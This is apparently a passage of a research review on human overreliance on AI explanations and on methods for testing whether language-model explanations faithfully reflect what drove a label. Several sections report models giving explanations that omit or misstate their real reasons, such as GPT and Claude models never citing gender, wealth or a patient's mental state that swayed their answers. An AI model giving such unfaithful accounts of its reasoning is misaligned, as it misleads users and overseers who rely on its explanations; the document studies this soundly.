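| Decisions based partly on the explanation | 61.4% | 59.5% | 34.4% |
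| Helpfulness (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 3.80 | 3.32 |

People found both kinds of explanation more helpful than the restatement, but the explanations had no significant effect on reliance, overall (p = 0.16) or on wrong predictions (p = 0.31). Confidence and trust didn't differ significantly either. People used right predictions more often than wrong ones by 37 points with verdict explanations, 39 with uncertainty explanations and 37 with none, so explanations hardly changed how well people told the two apart. The explanations may have saved some reading, since far fewer of the people who got them opened every document.

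Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence protects people from overreliance. That is plausible, but all three groups had the evidence, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without it. It was also designed to detect medium-sized effects, so the four-point rise in the use of wrong predictions when people saw verdict explanations could be a real effect too small to detect.

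The results don't measure accuracy in the usual sense, because "do more research" is not a verdict on the claim, and a cautious person could reasonably choose it even when the model was right. The right and wrong predictions also concerned different claims. Sun, whose thesis contains the published version of the study, lists them. For example, the model wrongly accepted the claim that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics and correctly rejected the claim that a satanic-themed hotel was opening in Texas. Some of the difference in reliance may reflect how believable the verdicts were to begin with.

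Sun also reports that people followed the model in 50% of the decisions for which they used the evidence and in 64% of the others. Reading the evidence may have made people more critical, but people who already doubted the model may also have been more likely to read it. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

### Whether fluent sentences mislead

The argument against fluent explanations is that a language model can write a convincing reason for a wrong label as easily as for a right one. If the explanations are equally convincing, they don't help the reader tell which labels are right, but they can still make the reader rely more on both right and wrong labels.

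Marusich and colleagues tested this with the control group that Si and colleagues lacked. They recruited 320 people to predict either whether someone's income exceeded a threshold or whether a student would pass a class. The data were tables of facts about each person rather than texts. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. The control group saw only the prediction, and the others also read an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

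The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.44), but they did affect reliance (p = 0.03). People followed the model more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. Reliance levelled off with the extreme version, although Marusich and colleagues had expected it to keep rising with persuasiveness. An unplanned analysis found that reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones.

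This is good evidence that explanations written as sentences can make people rely on a model more without making them better at telling its correct predictions from its wrong ones. The evidence that accuracy stayed the same is weaker. If a model is right 70% of the time and people rely on all its predictions five percentage points more often, their accuracy would rise by only two points, a gain the experiment could easily have missed.

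The effect of written explanations may depend on whether readers can check them, and Cohen and colleagues' experiments support this. On the LSAT questions, 20 people who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, compared with 72.5% for the 20 who also read ChatGPT-5's explanation. The explanations led people to follow right answers more often (89.2% instead of 62.5%) and to replace wrong answers with the correct one more often (47.5% instead of 27.5%). They may have helped because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument. However, the groups were small, and the paper gives identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for correcting the AI's wrong answers, so at least one may be a mistake.

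The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles, where a written argument is harder to compare with the picture. In one experiment, 27 people answered first alone, then with the AI's answer, then with an explanation, given as either sentences or a heatmap. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% with the AI's answer and 48.8% with the explanation. Only the explanation raised their confidence. In a second experiment, with 20 people per group, neither sentences nor heatmaps significantly improved accuracy over the AI's answer alone.

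Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose participants who could not check the answers. Five groups of 25 high-school graduates judged AI solutions to difficult Indian engineering entrance exam problems. Half of the solutions were wrong. Participants accepted 57.3% of solutions shown without an explanation and 66.0% of those shown with one that argued for the answer.

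Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations increase false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In their own figures, however, false trust fell from 47.3% without an explanation to 43.9% with one. Their other results imply that overreliance rose, with people accepting about 58% of wrong answers instead of 53%, but that false trust fell because acceptance of right answers rose more, from 61% to 75%. Arguments for and against the answer gave the lowest false trust, 40.9%, without raising overall acceptance. Like the LSAT result, this is evidence against the view that explanations can never help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

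Si and colleagues' results challenge the idea that people can catch wrong explanations by checking them against evidence. Their participants could compare the explanation with the passages, but when the explanation was wrong, their accuracy was only 0.43. This was not significantly better than the 0.35 for explanations alone, and it was lower than the 0.54 for passages alone. The amount of reading may explain the difference from Warren and colleagues' study. Si and colleagues showed ten passages averaging 188 words, whereas Warren and colleagues offered two documents and explanations that pointed to specific parts of them. Warren and colleagues also cite studies in which only 10% to 28% of people opened the links that an AI provided. Evidence probably helps only if checking it takes little effort, but none of these experiments varied that effort directly.

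Highlights and word scores don't clearly do better than natural-language explanations. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis which found that explanations based on features or rules often make people no more accurate than the prediction alone does. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues with a word-count classifier, in which similar examples improved people's overall performance but highlighted words did not. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an earlier experiment on sentiment classification and found that most explanations contained almost no information that could improve on people's own judgements, since anyone can read a short review and tell whether it is positive.

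Most of these participants were online volunteers without special expertise. The surveys had already noted the lack of studies with experts. A professional moderator who knows the policy well might catch errors that a volunteer would miss, or might be too busy to look for them.

Checking an explanation against the evidence can show whether the label is right, but not what led the classifier to it. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people saw responses one at a time and rated those with unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones.

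## Tests that compare the explanation with what the model used

To find out what led a classifier to its label, researchers have to experiment on the classifier itself. They can test highlights or word scores by deleting words from the input, but a free-text explanation doesn't mark which words to delete. For these explanations, they instead test whether the input words or internal states that led to the label also led to the explanation.

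### Deleting the highlight

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned deletion into a standard test. This benchmark of human highlights covers seven datasets and has two measures of faithfulness. If p(y | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to its chosen label y for the text x, and r is the highlight, then

comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without r)

sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | r alone).

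High comprehensiveness means that the classifier loses confidence without the highlighted words. A low sufficiency score is better, because it means that the highlighted words alone support the label.

The second invented classifier gave the film review "The plot is thin but the acting is not bad" a score of 0.5. With the score for "negative" fixed at 0, a score of s gives "positive" a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), which is 0.62 for this review. If the highlight is "not bad", deleting it leaves "thin" as the only scoring word and lowers the probability to 0.38, so comprehensiveness is 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24. The highlight alone gives a probability of 0.82, so sufficiency is 0.62 − 0.82 = −0.20. Sufficiency is negative because the classifier is more confident without "thin".

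These are good results, but other highlights of the same review expose problems with both measures (the differences in the table use unrounded probabilities):

| Highlight | Probability without it | Probability with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not bad | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.24 | −0.20 |
| not | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0 |
| acting | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 |
| thin, not, bad | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 |

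"Not" has the highest comprehensiveness because deleting it leaves "the acting is bad", which reverses the meaning. "Acting" has no influence on the classifier, but its sufficiency is still 0, normally a good value, because this classifier rates even an empty text as positive. Highlighting all three words that do influence the classifier gives the same results as highlighting "acting", because the effects of the three words cancel out.

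When an explanation scores every word, testers need a cut-off to decide which "important" words to delete. DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results, then do the same with random scores for comparison. On film reviews, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random scores, and its sufficiency was 0.093, compared with 0.330. Attention weights were more plausible than LIME's scores, matching the human highlights better (0.417 against 0.280 on a scale from 0 to 1), but they were less faithful as measured by comprehensiveness, at 0.129.

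A common objection is that deleting words produces texts unlike those the classifier was trained on. If the probability falls, the missing words may have been important, or the classifier may be reacting to a broken sentence. Comparison with random deletion helps, because random gaps also break sentences, but it can't fully separate these explanations, since deleting "not" does a different kind of damage from deleting "the". ROAR (remove and retrain) trains a new classifier on texts with the same share of words removed, so its training data includes such gaps, but the new classifier may rely on words that the original didn't use. DeYoung and colleagues keep the original classifier and accept the risk of unnatural texts.

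### Why the test fails for sentences

The sentence "The reviewer praises the acting" is not a passage of the review, so "x without r" has no meaning. Sufficiency can be calculated by giving the classifier the sentence instead of the review, but the result is useless. The invented classifier gives a score of 0.5 to "The reviewer praises the acting", to the far more accurate "'not bad' outweighs 'thin'", and to "The reviewer hates the acting", so all three have a sufficiency of 0.

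A classifier trained to read explanations avoids this problem but runs into another. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, trained one model to predict the correct answer from a human-written explanation alone and another to predict it from the explanation together with the input. They used e-SNLI and two versions of CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice questions that require common sense:

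| Dataset | Explanation alone | Explanation and input |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CoS-E, three answers | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| CoS-E, five answers | 68.6% | 80.8% |

One CoS-E question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. The explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time", which supplements the question rather than replacing it. A good explanation can therefore fail a sufficiency test. On e-SNLI the gap is small, probably because its creators asked annotators for self-contained explanations, though label leakage could also have contributed.

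*FaithLM* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses contradiction instead of deletion. It gives the model content that contradicts its explanation and checks whether the prediction changes. A change shows that the model responds to the new content, but does not necessarily mean that it relied on the original reason.

### Asking for the reasons as words from the input

Deletion works again if the language model has to give its reasons as words copied from the text. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, tested this with four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral. There were three tasks:

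- deciding whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, in English, Danish and Italian
- finding four signs of forced labour in news articles
- checking claims about climate change against passages from Wikipedia

For the first two tasks, a model had to give reasons only if its label was correct. The results therefore don't cover mistakes, where a faithful explanation would be especially useful.

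To compare the models' words with human highlights, Brandl and Eberle used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Agreement was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 on the English film reviews. On forced labour, it ranged from 0.12 for abuse of vulnerability to 0.48 for excessive overtime, which articles tend to report with obvious keywords such as "hours". On climate claims, it was between 0.12 and 0.24, but agreement among the human annotators was only 0.36, so there was no clear human standard to match.

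To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked words step by step and tracked the gap between the probabilities of the correct answer and its alternative. They left the climate claims out of this test. Because a model's chosen words come as an unranked set, the researchers ordered them by masking, at each step, the words that reduced the gap most. In this order, the models' own words produced the steepest falls in the gap, especially over the first 5% to 10% of tokens. The same words had much less effect when masked in random order.

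This makes the comparison with attribution methods unfair. Gradient×Input and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that trace an output back through the network, ranked the tokens by their own scores, whereas the models' words were ordered by the quantity that the test measures. The attribution methods also gave some of their highest scores to formatting, such as the marker for the beginning of the text. A network may well depend on that marker, but masking it removes no evidence about the review. Brandl and Eberle also cite an earlier study of ChatGPT by Huang and colleagues, in which neither self-explanations nor attribution methods were clearly more faithful.

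The comparison with human highlights is fairer, because Brandl and Eberle ordered those in the same way. Overall, the words the models picked were at least as faithful as the human highlights. This shows that a language model can pick out words that affect its label, but not that it has special knowledge of its own decision. The human annotators had never seen the model, and their highlights also lowered the probability. The models and the annotators may both have picked the words that matter for the task.

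### Whether the label and the sentence respond alike

Wiegreffe and colleagues set a more modest goal for free-text explanations. They argue that if an explanation describes how the model chose its label, the processes that produce the label and the explanation should at least be connected. They tested for this connection in T5-Base, a 220-million-parameter model they had trained to write a label and an explanation together.

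One test adds random noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens inside the model:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ².

The researchers increase σ² and check whether the label and the explanation degrade at the same values of σ². The model passes if they do. The researchers measure the explanation's quality automatically by calculating how much a separate model's accuracy improves when it receives the explanation as well as the input.

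On the three-answer version of CoS-E, accuracy fell most sharply as the variance σ² rose from 15 to 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20. For the hamburger question, the model answered "have fun" with a sensible explanation up to a variance of 15. At 20 it produced only fragments such as "a hamburger is a hamburger", with no valid answer or reason. Results on the other two datasets were similar.

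Passing this test is weak evidence that the label and the explanation are connected. Noise that leaves a model unable to write English will ruin both, even if nothing else links them. Two unrelated programs that read the same damaged text could also fail at the same noise level.

The other test compares the input words that matter for each output. A gradient measures how much an output score changes when an input changes very slightly. The importance of word i for the label is

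a_label(i) = Σ ‖∇ sₖ‖₁,

where sₖ is the score of output token k, ∇ sₖ is its gradient with respect to the embedding of word i, ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values in that gradient, and the sum runs over the tokens of the label. The same sum over the tokens of the explanation gives a_explanation(i). The procedure is then:

1. Remove the 10%, 20% or 30% of words that matter most for the explanation from every text, and train the model again.
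2. Check whether label accuracy falls further than it does after removing random words.
3. Repeat with the words that matter most for the label, and check the quality of the explanations.

On all three datasets, removing the words important to one output damaged the other more than removing random words did. But random words include many like "a" and "the", so random removal is easy to beat. In the race dog example, "track" and "yard" would matter for both the label and the explanation in almost any model that could do the task, even one whose explanation didn't describe its decision. Wiegreffe and colleagues accept that both properties are necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

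### Comparing contributions with CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, criticised the loose thresholds in those tests and proposed a continuous measure, CC-SHAP. It uses Shapley values, which divide an output among the input words, and needs neither noise nor retraining. The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate the Shapley value φⱼ of each input token j for the label by sampling combinations of tokens.
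2. Divide each value by the total size of all the values: rⱼ = φⱼ / Σ |φᵢ|. This puts every ratio between −1 and 1.
3. Do the same for every token of the explanation, and average the ratios for each input token over the whole explanation.
4. Compare the list of ratios for the label, C(P), with the list for the explanation, C(E), by their cosine similarity:

CC-SHAP = C(P) · C(E) / (‖C(P)‖ ‖C(E)‖).

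The result is 1 if the input tokens contribute in the same proportions to the label and the explanation, 0 if the two patterns are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite.

Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 models on five tasks, with 100 examples each, and every example took about four minutes. For explanations written after the label, the average scores on three of the tasks, including e-SNLI, were between −0.19 and 0.25. On e-SNLI, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored −0.08, and its chat version, which has extra training to follow instructions, scored 0.15. The corresponding Mistral models scored −0.08 and 0.18. Scores showed no clear trend with model size.

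High accuracy didn't guarantee a high CC-SHAP score either. On ComVE, where the model has to pick which of two statements is illogical, the larger Llama 2 chat model was right 94% of the time but scored only 0.02.

An explanation can get a perfect CC-SHAP score and still be false. Suppose a generator explains the film review's label, and its probability of writing "The reviewer praises the acting" depends on exactly the same score as the label does. Both outputs then have the same Shapley ratios: −0.33 for "thin", 0.50 for "not" and −0.17 for "bad". CC-SHAP is 1, although the classifier gives no weight to "acting".

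Suppose that another generator writes "'not bad' outweighs 'thin'" by copying the three words, and that each word makes its own mention more likely by the same amount. The explanation's three ratios are then all 0.33, and CC-SHAP is exactly 0 because "thin" and "bad" count against the label but in favour of their own mention. Ignoring the signs would raise the score to 0.93, but the misleading sentence would still score 1. CC-SHAP tests whether the same words influenced both outputs, but it does not test what the explanation claims about them. Parcalabescu and Frank describe it as a measure of self-consistency rather than faithfulness.

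### The score depends on the attribution method

A second weakness is that the attributions may be wrong. Different methods can disagree about which words mattered, and the test result changes with the method. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) tested two Llama models on multiple-choice questions. Replacing Shapley values with two faster methods allowed them to cover more than 85,000 decisions and 428,000 explanations. The two methods were LIME and layer integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

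They also compared cosine similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the words by importance:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dⱼ² / (m(m² − 1)),

where m is the number of input tokens and dⱼ is the difference between token j's rank for the answer and its rank for the explanation. These are the average scores for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on one set of commonsense questions:

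| Attribution method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Layer integrated gradients | 0.02 | 0.42 |

The explanations look more consistent with LIME by cosine similarity, but much more consistent with gradients by rank correlation. Admoni and colleagues used slightly different implementations of the model for LIME and gradients, which may explain part of the difference.

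They prefer rank correlation because it separates explanations more clearly. With LIME, the worst of five explanations for the same answer had an average rank correlation of 0.05 and the best had 0.32, while the cosine scores ranged only from 0.08 to 0.09. But a wide spread doesn't prove that the measure puts the explanations in the right order, since a noisy measure would also spread them out. Scores for right and wrong answers were nearly the same, so a high score doesn't indicate that the answer is correct.

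### Patching hidden states

Word contributions leave out what happens between the input and the output. At each layer, a language model computes a hidden state for every token, which is a list of numbers that later layers build on. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, compare the hidden states behind the answer with those behind the explanation. They use activation patching, which takes three runs of the model:

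1. In the clean run, the model processes the original text, and the researchers save its hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, they replace a few words so that the correct answer changes.
3. In the patched run, they repeat the corrupted run but insert one saved hidden state, for token i at layer l.

The effect of that hidden state is

C(i, l) = p(original answer in the patched run) − p(original answer in the corrupted run).

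Suppose a neural network gives the film review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and changing "not bad" to "not good" lowers this to 0.20. If copying one hidden state from the run on the original review into the run on the changed review raises the probability to 0.55, the effect of that state is 0.35. Repeating this for every layer, and for every token from the first replaced word onwards, gives a table of effects for the answer. The same procedure gives a table for the explanation, with effects averaged over the explanation's tokens. Causal Faithfulness is the cosine similarity between the two tables.

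Yeo and colleagues tested Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on 100 examples from each of three tasks. On e-SNLI, the basic versions scored 0.08, 0.26 and 0.34, and the chat versions scored 0.11, 0.41 and 0.39. The chat version scored higher than the basic version at every size on all three tasks. However, the basic versions had three worked examples in their prompts and the chat versions had none, which may explain some of the difference.

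They chose patching over Shapley values partly because the old objection to deletion also applies to Shapley values. Calculating them requires the model to process many strange combinations of words, whereas a text with a few words replaced still reads naturally. In a check on ComVE, they replaced an illogical statement with its logical counterpart, which reversed the smallest chat model's answer. Shapley values ranked the changed words above the rest, on average, in only 12% of the altered versions, while patching did so in nearly 95%.

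This is a reason to doubt the Shapley values, but the check also favours patching. The corrupted run differs from the clean one only because of the replaced words, so restoring the hidden states at those words is an obvious way to recover the original answer.

An explanation can also be false when it shares hidden states with the label prediction. A network could form a state that represents "this review is positive" and use it both to choose the label and to generate a false claim that the review praises the acting. The two tables would be similar even though the explanation gave the wrong reason.

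### Erasing the concepts that the explanation names

*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2025) tests an explanation's content by extracting its concepts and looking for each one inside the model. The researchers began with questions that require two facts, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* came from. An explanation would name the director, Ingmar Bergman, and the researchers checked whether they could decode that name from the model's hidden states. When the models answered correctly, the correct intermediate name was detectable in only 48% to 65% of cases. In the other cases, the models may have taken a shortcut, or the decoding method may have missed the name.

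Finding a concept in a hidden state doesn't prove that the model used it. For classification, Bhan and colleagues therefore erase the concept and watch the label:

1. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, extracts the concepts that the explanation gives as reasons, choosing from a fixed list.
2. For each concept, the researchers average the hidden states of texts that contain it and subtract the average for texts that don't. The result is a direction v in the model's internal space.
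3. They subtract this direction from the hidden state h of the text they are testing, h ← h − λv, and increase λ from 0 to 1.
4. They fit a straight line to the label's probability, p = β₀ + β₁λ. If the slope β₁ isn't statistically significant, they set the concept's importance to zero.

The faithfulness score is the share of the named concepts that turn out to be important. The printed formulas count a concept as important if the slope is positive, but erasing a concept that supports the label should lower the label's probability. The actual calculation presumably reverses the sign.

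The table shows average scores for sorting news stories by topic and for classifying legal documents. In each cell, the first figure is for texts that the model labelled correctly and the second is for its mistakes:

| Model | News stories | Legal documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 54.6% / 65.1% | 58.9% / 40.5% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 96.0% / 92.3% | 56.0% / 58.3% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 74.0% / 72.4% | 53.0% / 31.6% |
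| Mistral, 7 billion | 86.6% / 84.1% | 94.8% / 84.4% |

Scores were higher for correct labels in six of the eight comparisons, but often only slightly. Larger models didn't reliably do better. Some unfaithful explanations confused related topics, citing business concepts for a story the model had labelled as world news.

The test checks the content of the explanation more directly than CC-SHAP or patching does, but it relies on accurate directions. If stories about business often mention foreign countries, erasing the direction for "business" will partly erase "foreign countries" too, and the label may change because of that instead. A strong enough change can also push the hidden state outside its normal range, much as deletion produces unnatural texts. Bhan and colleagues keep λ at or below 1 to stop the model from breaking down.

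The score counts only the concepts an explanation names, so an explanation that names one minor concept and omits three decisive ones can still score 100%. A high score means little if almost any concept on the list would have passed for that text. The test also reduces the explanation to a list of concepts, so it can't check how the explanation relates them, and "not bad outweighs thin" would get the same score as "thin outweighs not bad."

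## Tests that change the input and read the explanation

Anyone who can run a language model can change the input text, run the model again and read the new explanation. If the change alters the label, the tester knows one thing that influenced the decision and can check whether the explanation mentions it. An operator can do this through a commercial service, where they usually can't patch the model's hidden states or erase concepts from them.

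### Inserting a word

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, turned this idea into the counterfactual test:

1. Insert a word or a short phrase into the text.
2. Run the model on the new text, and keep the case only if the label changes.
3. Look for the inserted words in the new explanation. If none of them appears, count the explanation as unfaithful.

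In one example, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the second is "A tall person in a suit". The model chose "neutral", meaning that the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it. Its explanation was "Not all men are tall." When the researchers changed the second sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model sensibly changed its label to "contradiction". But its new explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the colour.

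Atanasova and colleagues trained several versions of T5-Base on human explanations. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the inputs, as well as words proposed by a second trained network. The table shows the version with the most failures on each dataset. ComVE and CoS-E are the two commonsense datasets described earlier.

| Dataset | Texts where an insertion changed the label | Of these, explanation left out the inserted words | Failures as a share of all texts |
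|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 67% | 55% | 37% |
| ComVE | 62% | 84% | 52% |
| CoS-E | 67% | 88% | 59% |

The researchers tried up to 32 insertions on each text, and more attempts would probably have produced more failures, so the last column should not be read as an estimate of how many ordinary explanations are unfaithful. They acknowledge that an inserted word might change the label indirectly, by making the model rely on a different part of the text. They think this is rare, and that the explanation should mention the word even when it happens.

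Looking for the exact word can also give the wrong result. In the second invented classifier, adding "not" to "The acting is bad" makes the label positive. The explanation "The reviewer found the acting decent" reflects the effect of "not" but would fail the test because it doesn't contain the word. "The review is positive although it contains 'not'" would pass, even though it gets the effect backwards. Atanasova and colleagues checked 800 cases by hand and found no paraphrases of the inserted words, so the first error was rare in their experiment. It may be more common with newer models, which paraphrase more freely.

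### Rebuilding the input from the explanation

The same paper includes another test that turns the explanation into a new input. If the stated reasons were enough to produce the label, the model should give the new input the same label. Explanations in e-SNLI often follow templates such as "Just because X does not mean Y", so a program can use X as the first sentence of the new input and Y as the second.

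For example, the first sentence describes people talking outside a building, and the second describes them having a chat before going into the work building. The model chose "neutral" and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." But it chose "entailment", meaning that the second sentence follows from the first, when given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat". The stated reason therefore did not support the label. A better reason would have been that nothing in the first sentence shows the people are on their way to work.

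The researchers could rebuild between 39% and 45% of the e-SNLI inputs. The explanations failed on 8% to 10% of all inputs, or roughly a fifth of those rebuilt. For ComVE, they replaced the sensible sentence with the explanation and checked whether the model still picked the other sentence as nonsense. In this version, 23% to 40% of explanations failed. Passing it is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, because almost any sensible sentence could replace the original, whether or not it gives the model's reason. The researchers found no way to rebuild CoS-E inputs, and the test would be just as hard to apply to a film review or a social media post.

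### Measuring the size of the shift

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, identified two flaws in the insertion test. A model can get a perfect score by copying the whole input into its explanation, since the copy always contains the inserted word. The test also doesn't register changes in probability that leave the predicted label unchanged. A word that raises a label's probability from 49% to 51% can count as influential, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% does not.

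Their correlational counterfactual test (CCT) uses every insertion and measures how far it shifts the probabilities:

shift = ½ Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|,

where P(k) and Q(k) are the probabilities of label k before and after the insertion, and the sum runs over all labels. In one example, the first sentence has people riding in a carriage pulled by four horses, and the second says that the horses are scrawny. Changing "horses" to "joyous horses" in the first sentence lowered "neutral" from 75.0% to 4.9% and raised "contradiction" from 23.6% to 94.4%, a shift of 0.70. The explanation did mention the word: "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny."

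The score is the correlation between the shifts I and the mentions M, where M is 1 if the explanation contains the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't:

CCT = Σ (Iᵢ − Ī)(Mᵢ − M̄) / √[Σ (Iᵢ − Ī)² · Σ (Mᵢ − M̄)²].

Here is the calculation for four invented insertions, with a mean shift of 0.1925 and a mean mention of 0.5:

| Shift | Mentioned? | Shift minus mean | Mention minus mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
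| 0.40 | yes | 0.2075 | 0.5 | 0.104 |
| 0.05 | no | −0.1425 | −0.5 | 0.071 |
| 0.30 | no | 0.1075 | −0.5 | −0.054 |
| 0.02 | yes | −0.1725 | 0.5 | −0.086 |

The products add up to 0.035, and dividing by 0.324 gives a correlation of about 0.11. Whether an explanation mentions a word therefore tells us almost nothing about how much that word mattered. If only the largest shift had changed the label, the original test would have given these explanations a perfect score. If the third explanation had mentioned its word and the fourth had not, the correlation would have been 0.97. A model that copies every input into its explanation can't get a good score, because its explanations mention every word regardless of its effect.

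Siegel and colleagues applied both tests to Llama 2 models. These results are for the largest one, with 70 billion parameters, when it gave the label before the explanation. ECQA is a set of commonsense questions with five possible answers.

| Dataset | Explanations that left out a label-changing word | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.41 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.08 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.17 |

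ECQA scores best on the original test and worst on the correlation measure. Its explanations tend to repeat much of the question while ruling out each answer in turn, so they mention inserted words whether or not those words affected the prediction.

### Length of explanation and size of model

For commercial models that don't provide label probabilities, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, replaced the size of the shift with a yes-or-no value for whether the label changed, and called the resulting correlation phi-CCT. On models that do provide probabilities, phi-CCT explained 92% of the variation in the original CCT, while scores on the first insertion test explained 9%.

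One of their examples shows why a tester can't rely on common sense to guess which words matter. The first sentence of the input describes an older man sweeping the ground and another person entering "the building", and the second says that an older man is outdoors. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%, with the explanation that the man could be sweeping indoors. Changing "the building" to "the greyish building" raised the probability of "entailment" to 93.8%. The new explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and it didn't mention "greyish".

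Correlation has a weakness of its own, which is that the result depends on how often insertions change the label. Let t be the share of label-changing words that the explanations mention, f the share of other inserted words that they mention, and k the number of label-changing insertions divided by the number of others. Then

phi-CCT = √k · (t − f) / √[(tk + f)((1 − t)k + 1 − f)].

On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen's label. Suppose that long explanations mention 90% of the inserted words that change the label and 50% of those that don't, while short explanations mention 40% and 5%. With 1.4% of insertions changing the label, the short explanations would score 0.18 and the long ones 0.09. If half of all insertions changed the label, the long explanations would score slightly higher, at 0.44 to 0.42. Which style looks more faithful therefore depends partly on how often the randomly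 chosen words change the label.

Siegel and colleagues avoid this by asking each model for explanations of several lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". They plot t against f and measure the area under the curve, which is 0.5 if the mentions carry no information and 1 if they are perfect. The two invented styles together would give an area of 0.78, no matter how rare label changes were.

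Within each family, larger models had larger areas, and all the measures improved as models became more accurate at the task. Parcalabescu and Frank found no clear trend with size, but they tested only 11 models, compared with 75 in the newer study. The newer result is good evidence about ordinary tasks, although Siegel and colleagues warn against extending it to models whose explanations may conceal their real reasons. On commonsense questions, an accurate model probably uses reasons that people would also find convincing, so a plausible explanation will often be faithful. A classifier that relies on an author's ethnicity would be a much harder case.

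### Changing a concept instead of a word

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, looked for such cases by changing whole concepts, such as a person's gender or income. In an introductory example, GPT-3.5 was given a man and a woman as candidates for a nursing job and chose the woman in 74% of trials. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, in 70% of trials. The explanations cited age, skills and personal traits, but never gender.

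The full method compares each concept's effect on the answers with how often explanations cite it:

1. A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one concept removed or changed.
2. The model under test answers each version 50 times.
3. The causal effect of the concept is the average of D(answers after the change ‖ answers before it). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.
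4. GPT-4o also judges how often the explanations present the concept as a reason.
5. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the causal effects and the citation rates.

A single question has too few concepts for a reliable correlation, so a statistical model pools information across questions. Matton and colleagues used 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams:

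| Model | Social-bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The ranking is uncertain because there were so few questions. On the social-bias questions, the 90% interval is 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o. All three models are also several generations old. The specific influences the method found are more informative than the scores.

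In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven. Asked which man is generally incompetent, all three models nearly always answered "undetermined". The GPT models' explanations cited the question's ambiguity. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who asked for help, even though the question was just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had made the models cautious about social groups, an influence the explanations didn't mention. For GPT-4o, wealth had by far the largest effect of any concept in the question (0.64), yet its explanations never cited it. They always cited the men's tasks, which had an effect of only 0.03.

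When the researchers swapped the men's wealth in the same question, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help, who was now rich, but its explanations never mentioned wealth as a reason. Although GPT-3.5 had the higher average score, it left social bias out of its explanations more often than GPT-4o did, so a model with a better average can still have the more harmful omissions.

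One medical question was about a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and refused treatment. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They nearly always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10.

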